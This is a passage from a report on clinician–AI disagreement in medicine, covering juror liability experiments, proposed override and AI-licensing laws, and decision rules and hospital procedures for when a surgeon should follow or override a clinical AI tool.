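| Gave nonstandard care, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Gave standard care against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Gave nonstandard care against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The 2026 paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint.)

In the table, agreeing with the AI raised the rating among US adults in 2023 by 0.42 points, whether the care was standard (5.45 against 5.03) or nonstandard (5.16 against 4.74). Giving standard care raised it by 0.29 points. People acting as jurors therefore gave at least as much weight to the AI's opinion as to normal medical practice.

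The effect of agreement was 1.22 points in 2020. Tacconelli and colleagues describe their result as a replication, and the four ratings are in the same order, but their effect is only about a third as large. Public attitudes may have changed, or the later participants may have read less carefully. The researchers excluded nearly half of the Americans who took part in 2023 for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

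Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that when the AI recommends nonstandard care, accepting and rejecting its advice look equally reasonable. Their test does not support a conclusion that strong. They counted two ratings as equivalent if they differed by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the US adults. That margin is larger than the 0.71-point gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice, which they treat as important.

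Tobia and colleagues point out that because the patient was always harmed, the AI was wrong whenever the physician accepted its advice and right whenever the physician rejected it. On this reading, jurors forgive a physician more readily for following wrong advice than for rejecting right advice. They would judge the surgeon whose patient's appendix perforated more harshly than the one whose patient had a stroke.

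Experiments about radiologists had similar results. In one, where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, participants sided with the patient 56.3% of the time when no AI was involved, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* The radiologist's defence was much weaker when the AI had found the bleed, but it was not clearly helped by the AI missing it too.

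Information about the AI's errors can soften these judgements. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but a third did when told how often the AI was wrong in clearing a scan.

The same group then tested whether people's judgments of liability depend on when the radiologist reads the scan. In the case all 282 participants read, the AI correctly flagged bleeding, but the radiologist still saw none, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%)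 when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

That 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist who had no AI. Recording an answer first may therefore protect a clinician in court as well as help her notice disagreements with the software. The patient's injury was the same in both versions of the case, but the experiment can't show whether jurors were impressed by the early reading or simply by the second look.

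Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird expects radiologists to respond by agreeing with AI too often and ordering unnecessary follow-up tests. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 respondents were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI. However, *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software to prioritize chest X-rays* reports that in an NHS evaluation, radiologists who were wary of the software at first soon became comfortable disagreeing with it.

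None of these experiments involved a surgeon, and participants answered alone after reading a short description. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together, and many malpractice cases settle before trial. The experiments are therefore better evidence that disagreeing with AI counts against a doctor than of how often that doctor would lose a lawsuit.

### A right to override

A clinician who disagrees with software may also have to worry about her employer. *Healthcare workers warn*, an article by the AFT, a US union that represents nurses as well as teachers, reports union leaders' fear that employers will increasingly expect staff to follow AI recommendations instead of making their own assessments. It gives no figure for how many nurses already need permission to override software.

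The *Right to Override Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, addresses the same concern. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee that day. It has not become law and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

The bill would require an employer that uses decision-support software to let health professionals override it "in a timely manner" when they judge that an override is appropriate for the patient. The employer would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and consult a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. The employer could not dismiss, demote, discipline or give a worse schedule to someone for an override that followed these rules. An employee who suffered such retaliation could sue, and a court could award $5,000 to $20,000 per violation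 on top of other damages.

The bill defines software to include algorithms based on clinical guidelines as well as AI trained on data, so it would probably cover an ordinary drug-interaction alert. Hard stops would then be difficult to reconcile with the bill. A surgeon has arguably overridden the software in a timely manner if a pharmacist releases her blocked order within five minutes, but she hasn't overridden it at all if the pharmacist refuses. Requiring nurses to get a doctor's permission before departing from a sepsis alert would raise the same question, because the bill protects each professional's judgement within her own scope of practice.

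The bill would require employers to prohibit sharing override records that identify a professional, or a group small enough for people to guess who is in it. This could stop managers from ranking surgeons by how closely they follow a tool's advice. But the bill doesn't define "sharing", so it's unclear whether a department could still use the records to give surgeons the kind of regular feedback that seemed to help in Leeds. Hospitals could keep reviewing how well the software performed.

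The prohibition does not apply to telling patients about decisions in their care or to legal cases, including malpractice suits. The bill also states that it does not protect anyone from a malpractice claim over an override. A surgeon who rejected correct advice could therefore keep her job but lose a malpractice suit, in which the patient's lawyer could use the record of her decision.

### A licence for the software

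The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, instead proposes letting a company hold both the authority and the liability. Its model state law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including "fully autonomous" AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision of each case.

A company would start with a provisional licence, normally for two years. To get a full one, it would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty. It would owe patients who relied on its treatment the same kind of legal duty that a doctor does, and it would need malpractice insurance. Software that only advises professionals who make their own decisions would generally need no licence, so most of the tools in the appendicitis case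 would fall outside the scheme, and the surgeon would remain responsible for using them.

Michael Massey, a resident physician whom AFT interviewed, said there didn't seem to be any accountability in the proposal when AI makes a mistake. The text does provide some, since patients could sue the company and the state could revoke its licence. There are more specific reasons for concern:

- **Approval:** if the regulator misses a 90-day deadline, the company gets a temporary provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements.
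- **Compensation:** states would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except in cases such as gross negligence.
- **Insurance:** the suggested cover is $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. A faulty update could injure many patients at once, and three full claims would exhaust that amount. The act does tell regulators to consider the number of patients.
- **Evidence:** the company must keep a copy of each version of its algorithm for only two years, and need not keep parts it can't access, such as another firm's LLM. A patient who sued later might be unable to find out why the AI acted as it did.
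- **Restrictions:** six of the nine members of an advisory board would have to approve any rule that materially limited what licensed AI may do. Only four seats are reserved for health professionals.

The institute argues that shortages and long waits already harm patients, and that AI is safer inside the health system than outside it. Health workers who oppose the plan doubt that it would fix the shortages. Vicky Byrd, who leads the Montana Nurses Association, told AFT that the plan would give hospitals another reason not to invest in safe staffing. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for an independent physicians' group, said in *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) that a trained human should serve as a safety check, especially while the models are so new.

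No state appears to have adopted the model law. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The institute posted a revised version in September and could lobby Montana next, according to AFT.

Delaware's House passed a bill that would bar AI from holding a licence as a nurse, physician or physician assistant, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware Healthcare groups support bill that says AI is not a doctor* (2026). The bill received 38 votes in favour, with three members absent, and then went to a Senate committee. Other states have passed narrower laws. A Texas law allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment if they tell their patients and stay within the scope of their own licence, according to an AMA briefing. By the end of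 July 2026, 22 states had enacted 33 laws on AI in health care, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026).

The American Medical Association sides with Delaware. Its page *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI* announces a new policy on the technology's limits. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the association's guidance treats AI as support for physicians' judgement, not a replacement for it. It also reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Physicians know the work well, but they also have an interest in keeping that authority, so the survey is weak evidence about what is safest for patients.

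### Is the clinician a safeguard or someone to blame?

Some physicians think having final authority is bad for their profession. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in the *BMJ* article *Clinician in the loop* that requiring clinicians to review AI output shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably catch its errors.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a thyroid scan to be harmless, while an AI flags it as probably cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's answer, the patient may have a needless biopsy. A doctor who rejects it has to document and justify the decision, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. They note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output in this way, although clinicians are already working at the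 limits of their time and attention.

The evidence on automation bias supports them, because errors in an LLM's advice misled even physicians trained to judge its output. The juror experiments also suggest that a doctor may be held liable for disagreeing with the tool. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) similarly argues that review often becomes a quick approval that reassures people without protecting them.

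Emanuel and colleagues also criticise physician review, but they would instead let AI work alone where it is consistently better. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' argument does not support that, because a developer who escapes responsibility for software that doctors check could just as easily escape it for software that nobody checks.

Clinicians can review the software's advice effectively if hospitals give them the means to do it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Even imperfect review has some value, because a physician who keeps two-thirds of her right answers when the software is wrong still stops many errors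 from reaching patients. She may also have information the software lacks, as the NHS radiologists did when they compared an X-ray with the patient's history and earlier images.

This reply doesn't justify holding the surgeon solely responsible. She can't assess an opaque recommendation in thirty seconds during an operation, and a hard stop prevents her from intervening. A hospital that puts her in either position could sign a contract under which the software's maker pays for harm from faults she had no reasonable chance of detecting.

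## When the clinician and the tool disagree, whose answer should prevail?

A surgeon usually has the legal right to reject a tool's advice, but that doesn't tell her when she should. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel and colleagues quote the American College of Physicians' position that AI "should not replace physician decision-making", and argue the opposite. Both positions are general, but whether a surgeon should follow a tool's advice about a particular patient depends on how often the tool is right when it contradicts her, and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

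### How often is the tool right when they disagree?

A tool's overall accuracy includes easy cases in which the surgeon would have given the same answer. Only the cases where the tool and the surgeon disagree matter for deciding whose answer should prevail.

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time about whether a patient has appendicitis, and a surgeon is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a case that misleads one is no more likely to mislead the other. In 100 patients, the results would be:

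| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Surgeon wrong** | 18 | 2 |

They disagree about 26 patients, and the tool is right about 18 of them, or 69%. If the tool's accuracy is $t$ and the surgeon's is $c$, the tool's share of right answers among disagreements is

$$\frac{t(1-c)}{t(1-c) + c(1-t)}$$

A tool's answer can deserve to prevail on one subject but not on another. If the tool is right 85% of the time on every subject, and the surgeon is right 90% of the time about abdominal pain, the tool is right in only 39% of their disagreements about abdominal pain. If she is right 60% of the time about blood disorders, the tool is right in 79% of their disagreements about blood disorders. Most of the queries surgeons make to OpenEvidence concern topics outside surgery, where the 79% figure is the better guide.

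The surgeon's and the tool's errors are seldom fully independent, because a misleading scan can lead both to the wrong answer. If both were wrong about the same six patients instead of two, and their overall accuracies stayed the same, they would disagree about 18 patients and the tool would be right about 14 of them (78%). Overlapping errors strengthen the case for the tool when the two disagree, but they make agreement less reassuring. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss this danger as "false confirmation", in which a clinician becomes surer of a wrong answer because the AI gave it too.

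### What the CORA counts imply

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, in which physicians answered questions before and after seeing CORA's answer and citations, reports enough detail to test this on real disagreements. The researchers did not report the comparison below, which is calculated here from the study's counts.

In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was initially right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of those (78%).

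| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's first answer | 521 | 70.8% |
| What physicians did after seeing CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| Follow CORA only if a citation seems to support it | 619 | 84.1% |
| Always follow CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Always pick whichever was right | 692 | 94.0% |

When either CORA or the physician was right, but not both, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) where the physician thought a citation supported its answer, and in 50 of 75 (67%) where the physician did not. The lack of a supporting citation was a good reason to trust CORA less, but not for physicians to prefer their own answers, because CORA was still right more often. Yet physicians preferred their own answers in most of the 50 cases where they saw no supporting citation and CORA was right.

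*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why, leaving aside law and ethics, a person should take part at all if always following the AI works better. A possible reason, shown in the table's last row, is that physicians were right and CORA wrong in 48 decisions. Anyone who could recognise those decisions, and followed CORA in the rest, would beat CORA by 6.5 percentage points. The physicians kept their right answers in 31 of the 48, but they also rejected CORA's advice in 61 decisions where it would have corrected their mistakes.

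Most of these questions came from medical exams, which limits what we can conclude. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so the physicians had no information about the patient that CORA lacked. They were also told not to look anything up or ask a colleague. And the researchers used only the 45.5% of their question bank for which CORA's search had rated its sources sufficient.

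The underlying model may also have seen some of the public exam questions in training. CORA, using the same model, correctly answered 62.2% of questions drawn from recent case reports, which had no answer options. Much of that drop could come from the harder format, but the tool's accuracy on an unfamiliar problem may still be well below 87.5%. The calculation is a stronger reason to defer to a tested tool on textbook questions than about a patient the surgeon has just examined.

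### How bad would each mistake be?

Even a tool that is usually right may not deserve to prevail if its mistakes are much worse than the surgeon's. Let $p$ be the tool's chance of being right in this disagreement, $F$ the harm of following wrong advice and $R$ the harm of rejecting right advice. Following the tool leads to an average harm of $(1-p)F$, and rejecting it leads to $pR$. Following it is better if

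$$p > \frac{F}{F+R}$$

If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the surgeon should follow whichever answer is more likely to be right.

Suppose a tool predicts that a growth in a patient's pancreas is cancer and recommends removing part of the organ, but the surgeon thinks the growth is harmless. If she operates and the tool was wrong, the patient has had unnecessary, irreversible major surgery and may develop diabetes, which we can count as a harm of 30 on an invented scale. If she sends the patient home and the tool was right, the cancer grows untreated, which we can count as a harm of 70. She should therefore operate if the chance of cancer is above 30/(30 + 70), or 30%, even if the tool is probably wrong.

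But she could repeat the scan in six weeks. If the tool was right, that delay might cause a harm of only 10. The threshold for operating immediately would then rise to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%. Being able to operate later makes an irreversible operation today much harder to justify.

The tool's chance of being right depends on which answer it gives, so the 69% from the earlier example is the wrong figure to compare with that threshold. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 such patients have cancer, and that the tool correctly classifies 90% of patients with cancer and 90% of those without. Suppose also that the surgeon correctly classifies 80% of each group, and that the tool's errors and the surgeon's are independent within each group.

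| Disagreement | Patients | Tool right | Chance needed to follow the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool predicts cancer, surgeon doesn't | 90 | 18 (20%) | 75% |
| Surgeon suspects cancer, tool doesn't | 170 | 162 (95%) | 25% |

In the second row, following the tool means repeating the scan instead of operating, so the harm from wrongly following it and the harm from wrongly overriding it are swapped. Across both rows, the tool is right in 180 of 260 disagreements, or 69%. Yet when they disagree, this surgeon should hardly ever operate on the tool's advice, but should nearly always wait if it recommends waiting. A hospital that knew only the 69% might let the tool override her in the wrong cases.

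The rule doesn't always favour waiting. If a patient has a perforated bowel, a few hours' delay can be as irreversible as an operation, so a tool's advice to wait should override the surgeon only if it is almost certainly right.

### Formulas against clinical judgement

The surgeon may not know $p$ and may overrate her own judgement when she guesses it. Researchers, mostly in psychology, had been comparing clinicians with formulas for decades before LLMs existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 of these comparisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method did at least as well as informal judgement in every one.

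One early study compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale at predicting how 343 people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. By the published figures, the scale was correct about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%. Some of the items were clinicians' own impressions of the patient, so the scale replaced only the way clinicians combined their observations, much as the Leeds program did with surgeons' findings.

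Grove and colleagues later gathered 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Formulas and other mechanical methods were clearly better than clinicians in 64, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in eight. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and their experience made little difference. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that a 2006 analysis of 48 predictions found a similar split, with 52% favouring statistical methods and 10% favouring clinicians.

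Recht argues that prediction rules outperform clinicians almost automatically because of how researchers score their predictions. Suppose 100 patients look identical on every recorded finding, and 70 of them have appendicitis. A rule that predicts appendicitis for all of them is right 70 times. A surgeon who predicts it for 70 of them, but can't tell which 70 have it, is right 58 times on average (70% of 70 plus 30% of 30). With the same information, she can't beat the rule on average, and any inconsistency lowers her expected accuracy.

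Meehl's argument applies only when there is a short list of possible outcomes, a computer can read the data, and the future resembles the past. Diagnosing appendicitis in the man with abdominal pain fits these conditions well, but deciding how to manage his warfarin, antibiotics and operation together fits them poorly. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

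Grove and Meehl also thought a formula with a strong advantage was unlikely to lose it in a new clinic. That was too confident for surgery, since doctors in three Scottish hospitals were more accurate than a Leeds-type program. But they were right that a clinician shouldn't assume she is the exception. Without a record of her own predictions, she has no better reason to believe she is than the clinicians who proved less accurate than the formula.

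### The broken leg

The surgeon can be more accurate than the rule if she has relevant information that it leaves out. Grove and Meehl imagine a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The professor has just broken a thigh bone and is in a hip cast, so anyone who knows this should ignore the formula.

Suppose a tool puts a patient's chance of appendicitis at 80%, but his appendix was removed ten years ago at a hospital whose records the tool can't access. His current surgeon can check the operation report, and the earlier removal nearly rules out appendicitis.

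A surgeon's impression that the patient "looks too well for appendicitis" isn't a broken leg that justifies overriding the tool, because two surgeons might disagree about how he looks, some people with appendicitis look well, and the tool may already have counted his normal temperature. The fact that every patient is unique doesn't justify it either. Grove and Meehl ask how a patient would react if he wanted to know an operation's death rate and his doctor replied that statistics don't apply to individuals.

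They also argue that most overrides by clinicians must be wrong. When the clinician and the formula agree, they are equally accurate. If clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they aren't.

Clinicians can be wrong in most of their disagreements with a formula and still be right in most of those where they know a decisive fact. Suppose they disagree with a formula 100 times. In 20 cases they know a decisive fact, and they are right in 15. In the other 80 they have the same facts as the formula but weigh them differently, and they are right in 24. They are right in only 39 cases overall, but banning the 20 overrides based on a decisive fact would make care worse. Grove and Meehl recognised this possibility, recommended a high threshold for overriding, and knew of no study that had tested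 it.

The CORA results give an idea of how the second kind of disagreement turns out, because the physicians and the tool were given the same question. Where only one was right at first and the physician did not adopt CORA's answer, the physician was right in 31 of 92 cases (34%). At the Cedars-Sinai online clinic, where physicians could know things the AI didn't, reviewers preferred the physician's decision in 52 of the 148 visits in which they rated one side better (35%). The two percentages measure different things, but neither suggests that physicians usually make the better choice when they depart from the software. Neither study separated overrides based on a fact the software lacked from other overrides.

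Until someone does, a surgeon's override deserves the most weight when she can point to a fact that others could check, that the tool lacked, and that would change the answer by itself. The reasons for keeping the metronidazole order meet these conditions, and so do the reasons given by doctors in the Strom trial whose patients needed both drugs. A surgeon is more likely to be claiming too much if the tool already had the fact or if the fact would shift the probability only slightly.

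Clinicians must pay attention to the patient to notice such facts, and some software may reduce that attention. AHRQ warns that clinicians who let AI write their notes may remember fewer details about the patient than if they had written the notes themselves.

Australia's system for funding home care makes no allowance for exceptions like the broken leg. An assessor gathers information about an older person, and an algorithm then decides how much care the government will fund. The assessor cannot change the result even if it looks wrong, according to Liao, although early guidance had promised a way to override it. At a Senate inquiry reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the assessors was. They can still supply the algorithm's data, but if the form has no place for someone's most important need, an assessor who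 notices it can't act on it.

### Facts and goals

The surgeon and the tool may recommend different treatments even when no facts are in dispute. Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding from the gut and an undisputed small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician prefers to watch the patient closely without drugs, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding.

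The surgeon and the tool may disagree because they predict different outcomes or because their recommendations reflect different judgments about which risks are worth taking. If the tool estimates the risk of a serious bleed at 2% and the surgeon estimates it at 10%, at least one estimate is wrong, and knowing what the patient wants won't help determine which. If both estimate the risk at 5% but recommend different treatments, they disagree only about whether that risk is worth taking, and the patient should decide. The surgeon can find out which kind of disagreement she has by comparing her predictions for each treatment with the tool's.

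Patients should also help score the harms in the threshold formula. In the pancreas example, a needless operation scored 30 and a six-week delay in treating cancer scored 10, so the tool had to be at least 75% likely to be right before the surgeon operated. A patient who dreads the delay as much as needless surgery might score both at 30, which lowers the threshold to 50%. Another patient, whose brother has been miserable living with diabetes, might score needless surgery higher, which raises the threshold. The surgeon should make sure that each patient understands the likely consequences, but she shouldn't replace their scores with her own.

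A tool that returns only a recommendation hides the scores someone else chose for the possible outcomes. The original AI Clinician's reward, for example, depended only on survival. A patient who cares more about living independently might want a different treatment, even if the software is right about survival. Surgeons have preferences too, perhaps for operating, so their recommendations may not reflect the patient's goals either.

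### Defer, scrutinise or collaborate

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu questioned whether the trial of ChatGPT output with planted errors showed automation bias. They propose that physicians defer to AI in some situations, scrutinise it in others and collaborate with it in the rest. The conditions in the table below are this report's own and apply the reasoning above to surgery.

| Response | When it makes sense | Example |
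|---|---|---|
| Defer | The tool has a better record on this question, has the relevant facts and passes the harm threshold | Which drugs interact with warfarin |
| Scrutinise | Its record is unknown, or wrong advice would lead to something irreversible | Removing part of the pancreas |
| Collaborate | The surgeon and the tool each have information the other lacks | Planning the whole admission of a patient with appendicitis |

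The same tool can fall in different rows for different patients. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* advises physicians to treat AI like a colleague with slightly different expertise. They should weigh its advice by its past performance compared with theirs and by its confidence in the case. The physicians in that study mostly followed the AI when it was right and were less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

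A tool's low confidence in its answer is not always a reason to prefer the surgeon's. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* tested an AI that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will be able to remove. The cases that the AI got wrong with the lowest confidence were similarly difficult for the human expert. On ten new patients, the AI's average accuracy was 73% and the expert's was 53%. Ten patients and one expert are too few to show which is better, but the difficult cases suggest that the surgeon may need a third source of information when the tool's confidence is low.

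### A colleague, a pause or a written reason

A hospital can respond to a disagreement without letting the software overrule the clinician. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which a second physician gives an opinion whenever a diagnostic AI contradicts the first.

On a yes-or-no question, the second physician has the deciding vote. In the example with 26 disagreements among 100 patients, a second physician who was right 80% of the time would settle about 21 of them correctly, compared with 18 if everyone followed the tool. That is one more right answer for about every nine consultations. But disagreements are often the hard cases, and if the second physician's accuracy on them fell below 69%, following the tool would be better.

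The colleague should also judge the case before hearing the surgeon's opinion. If she heard it first and repeated it half the time, she would settle only about 55% of the disagreements correctly. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, the Max Planck study of mixed groups, even one physician and one LLM did better together than either did alone, because their right answers coincided while their mistakes were scattered over many diagnoses. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* found that, in classification tasks, pairing a machine with a less accurate person could work better than pairing it with another machine. A second AI might therefore add less than one would expect from its test scores, especially if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

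Pozzi and colleagues object that a second physician takes time that some patients don't have and may recommend yet another treatment. They also point out that the rule ignores cases in which the physician and the AI agree on a wrong answer. These are good reasons not to call a colleague about every disagreement, but they are weak objections when the operation is irreversible and can safely wait until morning.

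They prefer to treat disagreement as a reason to think again, and they decline to offer a standard procedure. In their example, the physician might settle on a short course of blood thinners. That could be the best treatment, but a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two recommendations. The patient could bleed from the drug and still get too little to treat the clot. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with compromise by quoting a statistician's joke that if some people said the earth turned one way and others said it turned the other way, someone would suggest it did a little of each.

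A pause is most useful if it will produce new information. The surgeon who suspects appendicitis can examine the man again in two hours, and the one worried about the pancreas can repeat the scan. If nothing will have changed by then, waiting only delays treatment, as it did for the four patients in the Strom trial. The hospital can set a deadline for the decision so that a pause doesn't become a refusal by default.

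Asking for a written reason is the least demanding option, but it does little by itself, because busy clinicians choose whatever answer closes the prompt. A more useful form would ask the surgeon which fact the tool lacked. If the tool could use that fact, she could enter it and see whether the tool's advice changed. If it couldn't, or if she weighed the evidence differently, the form would record that.

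Someone would then have to compare the surgeons' reasons with what happened to the patients, including those for whom the surgeon took the tool's advice. After a few hundred disagreements, the hospital could begin to answer the question that Grove and Meehl left open. If overrides based on a fact the tool lacked were usually right and other overrides were usually wrong, the hospital could let surgeons override freely when the tool lacked a fact and ask for a second opinion on other overrides when the stakes were high.
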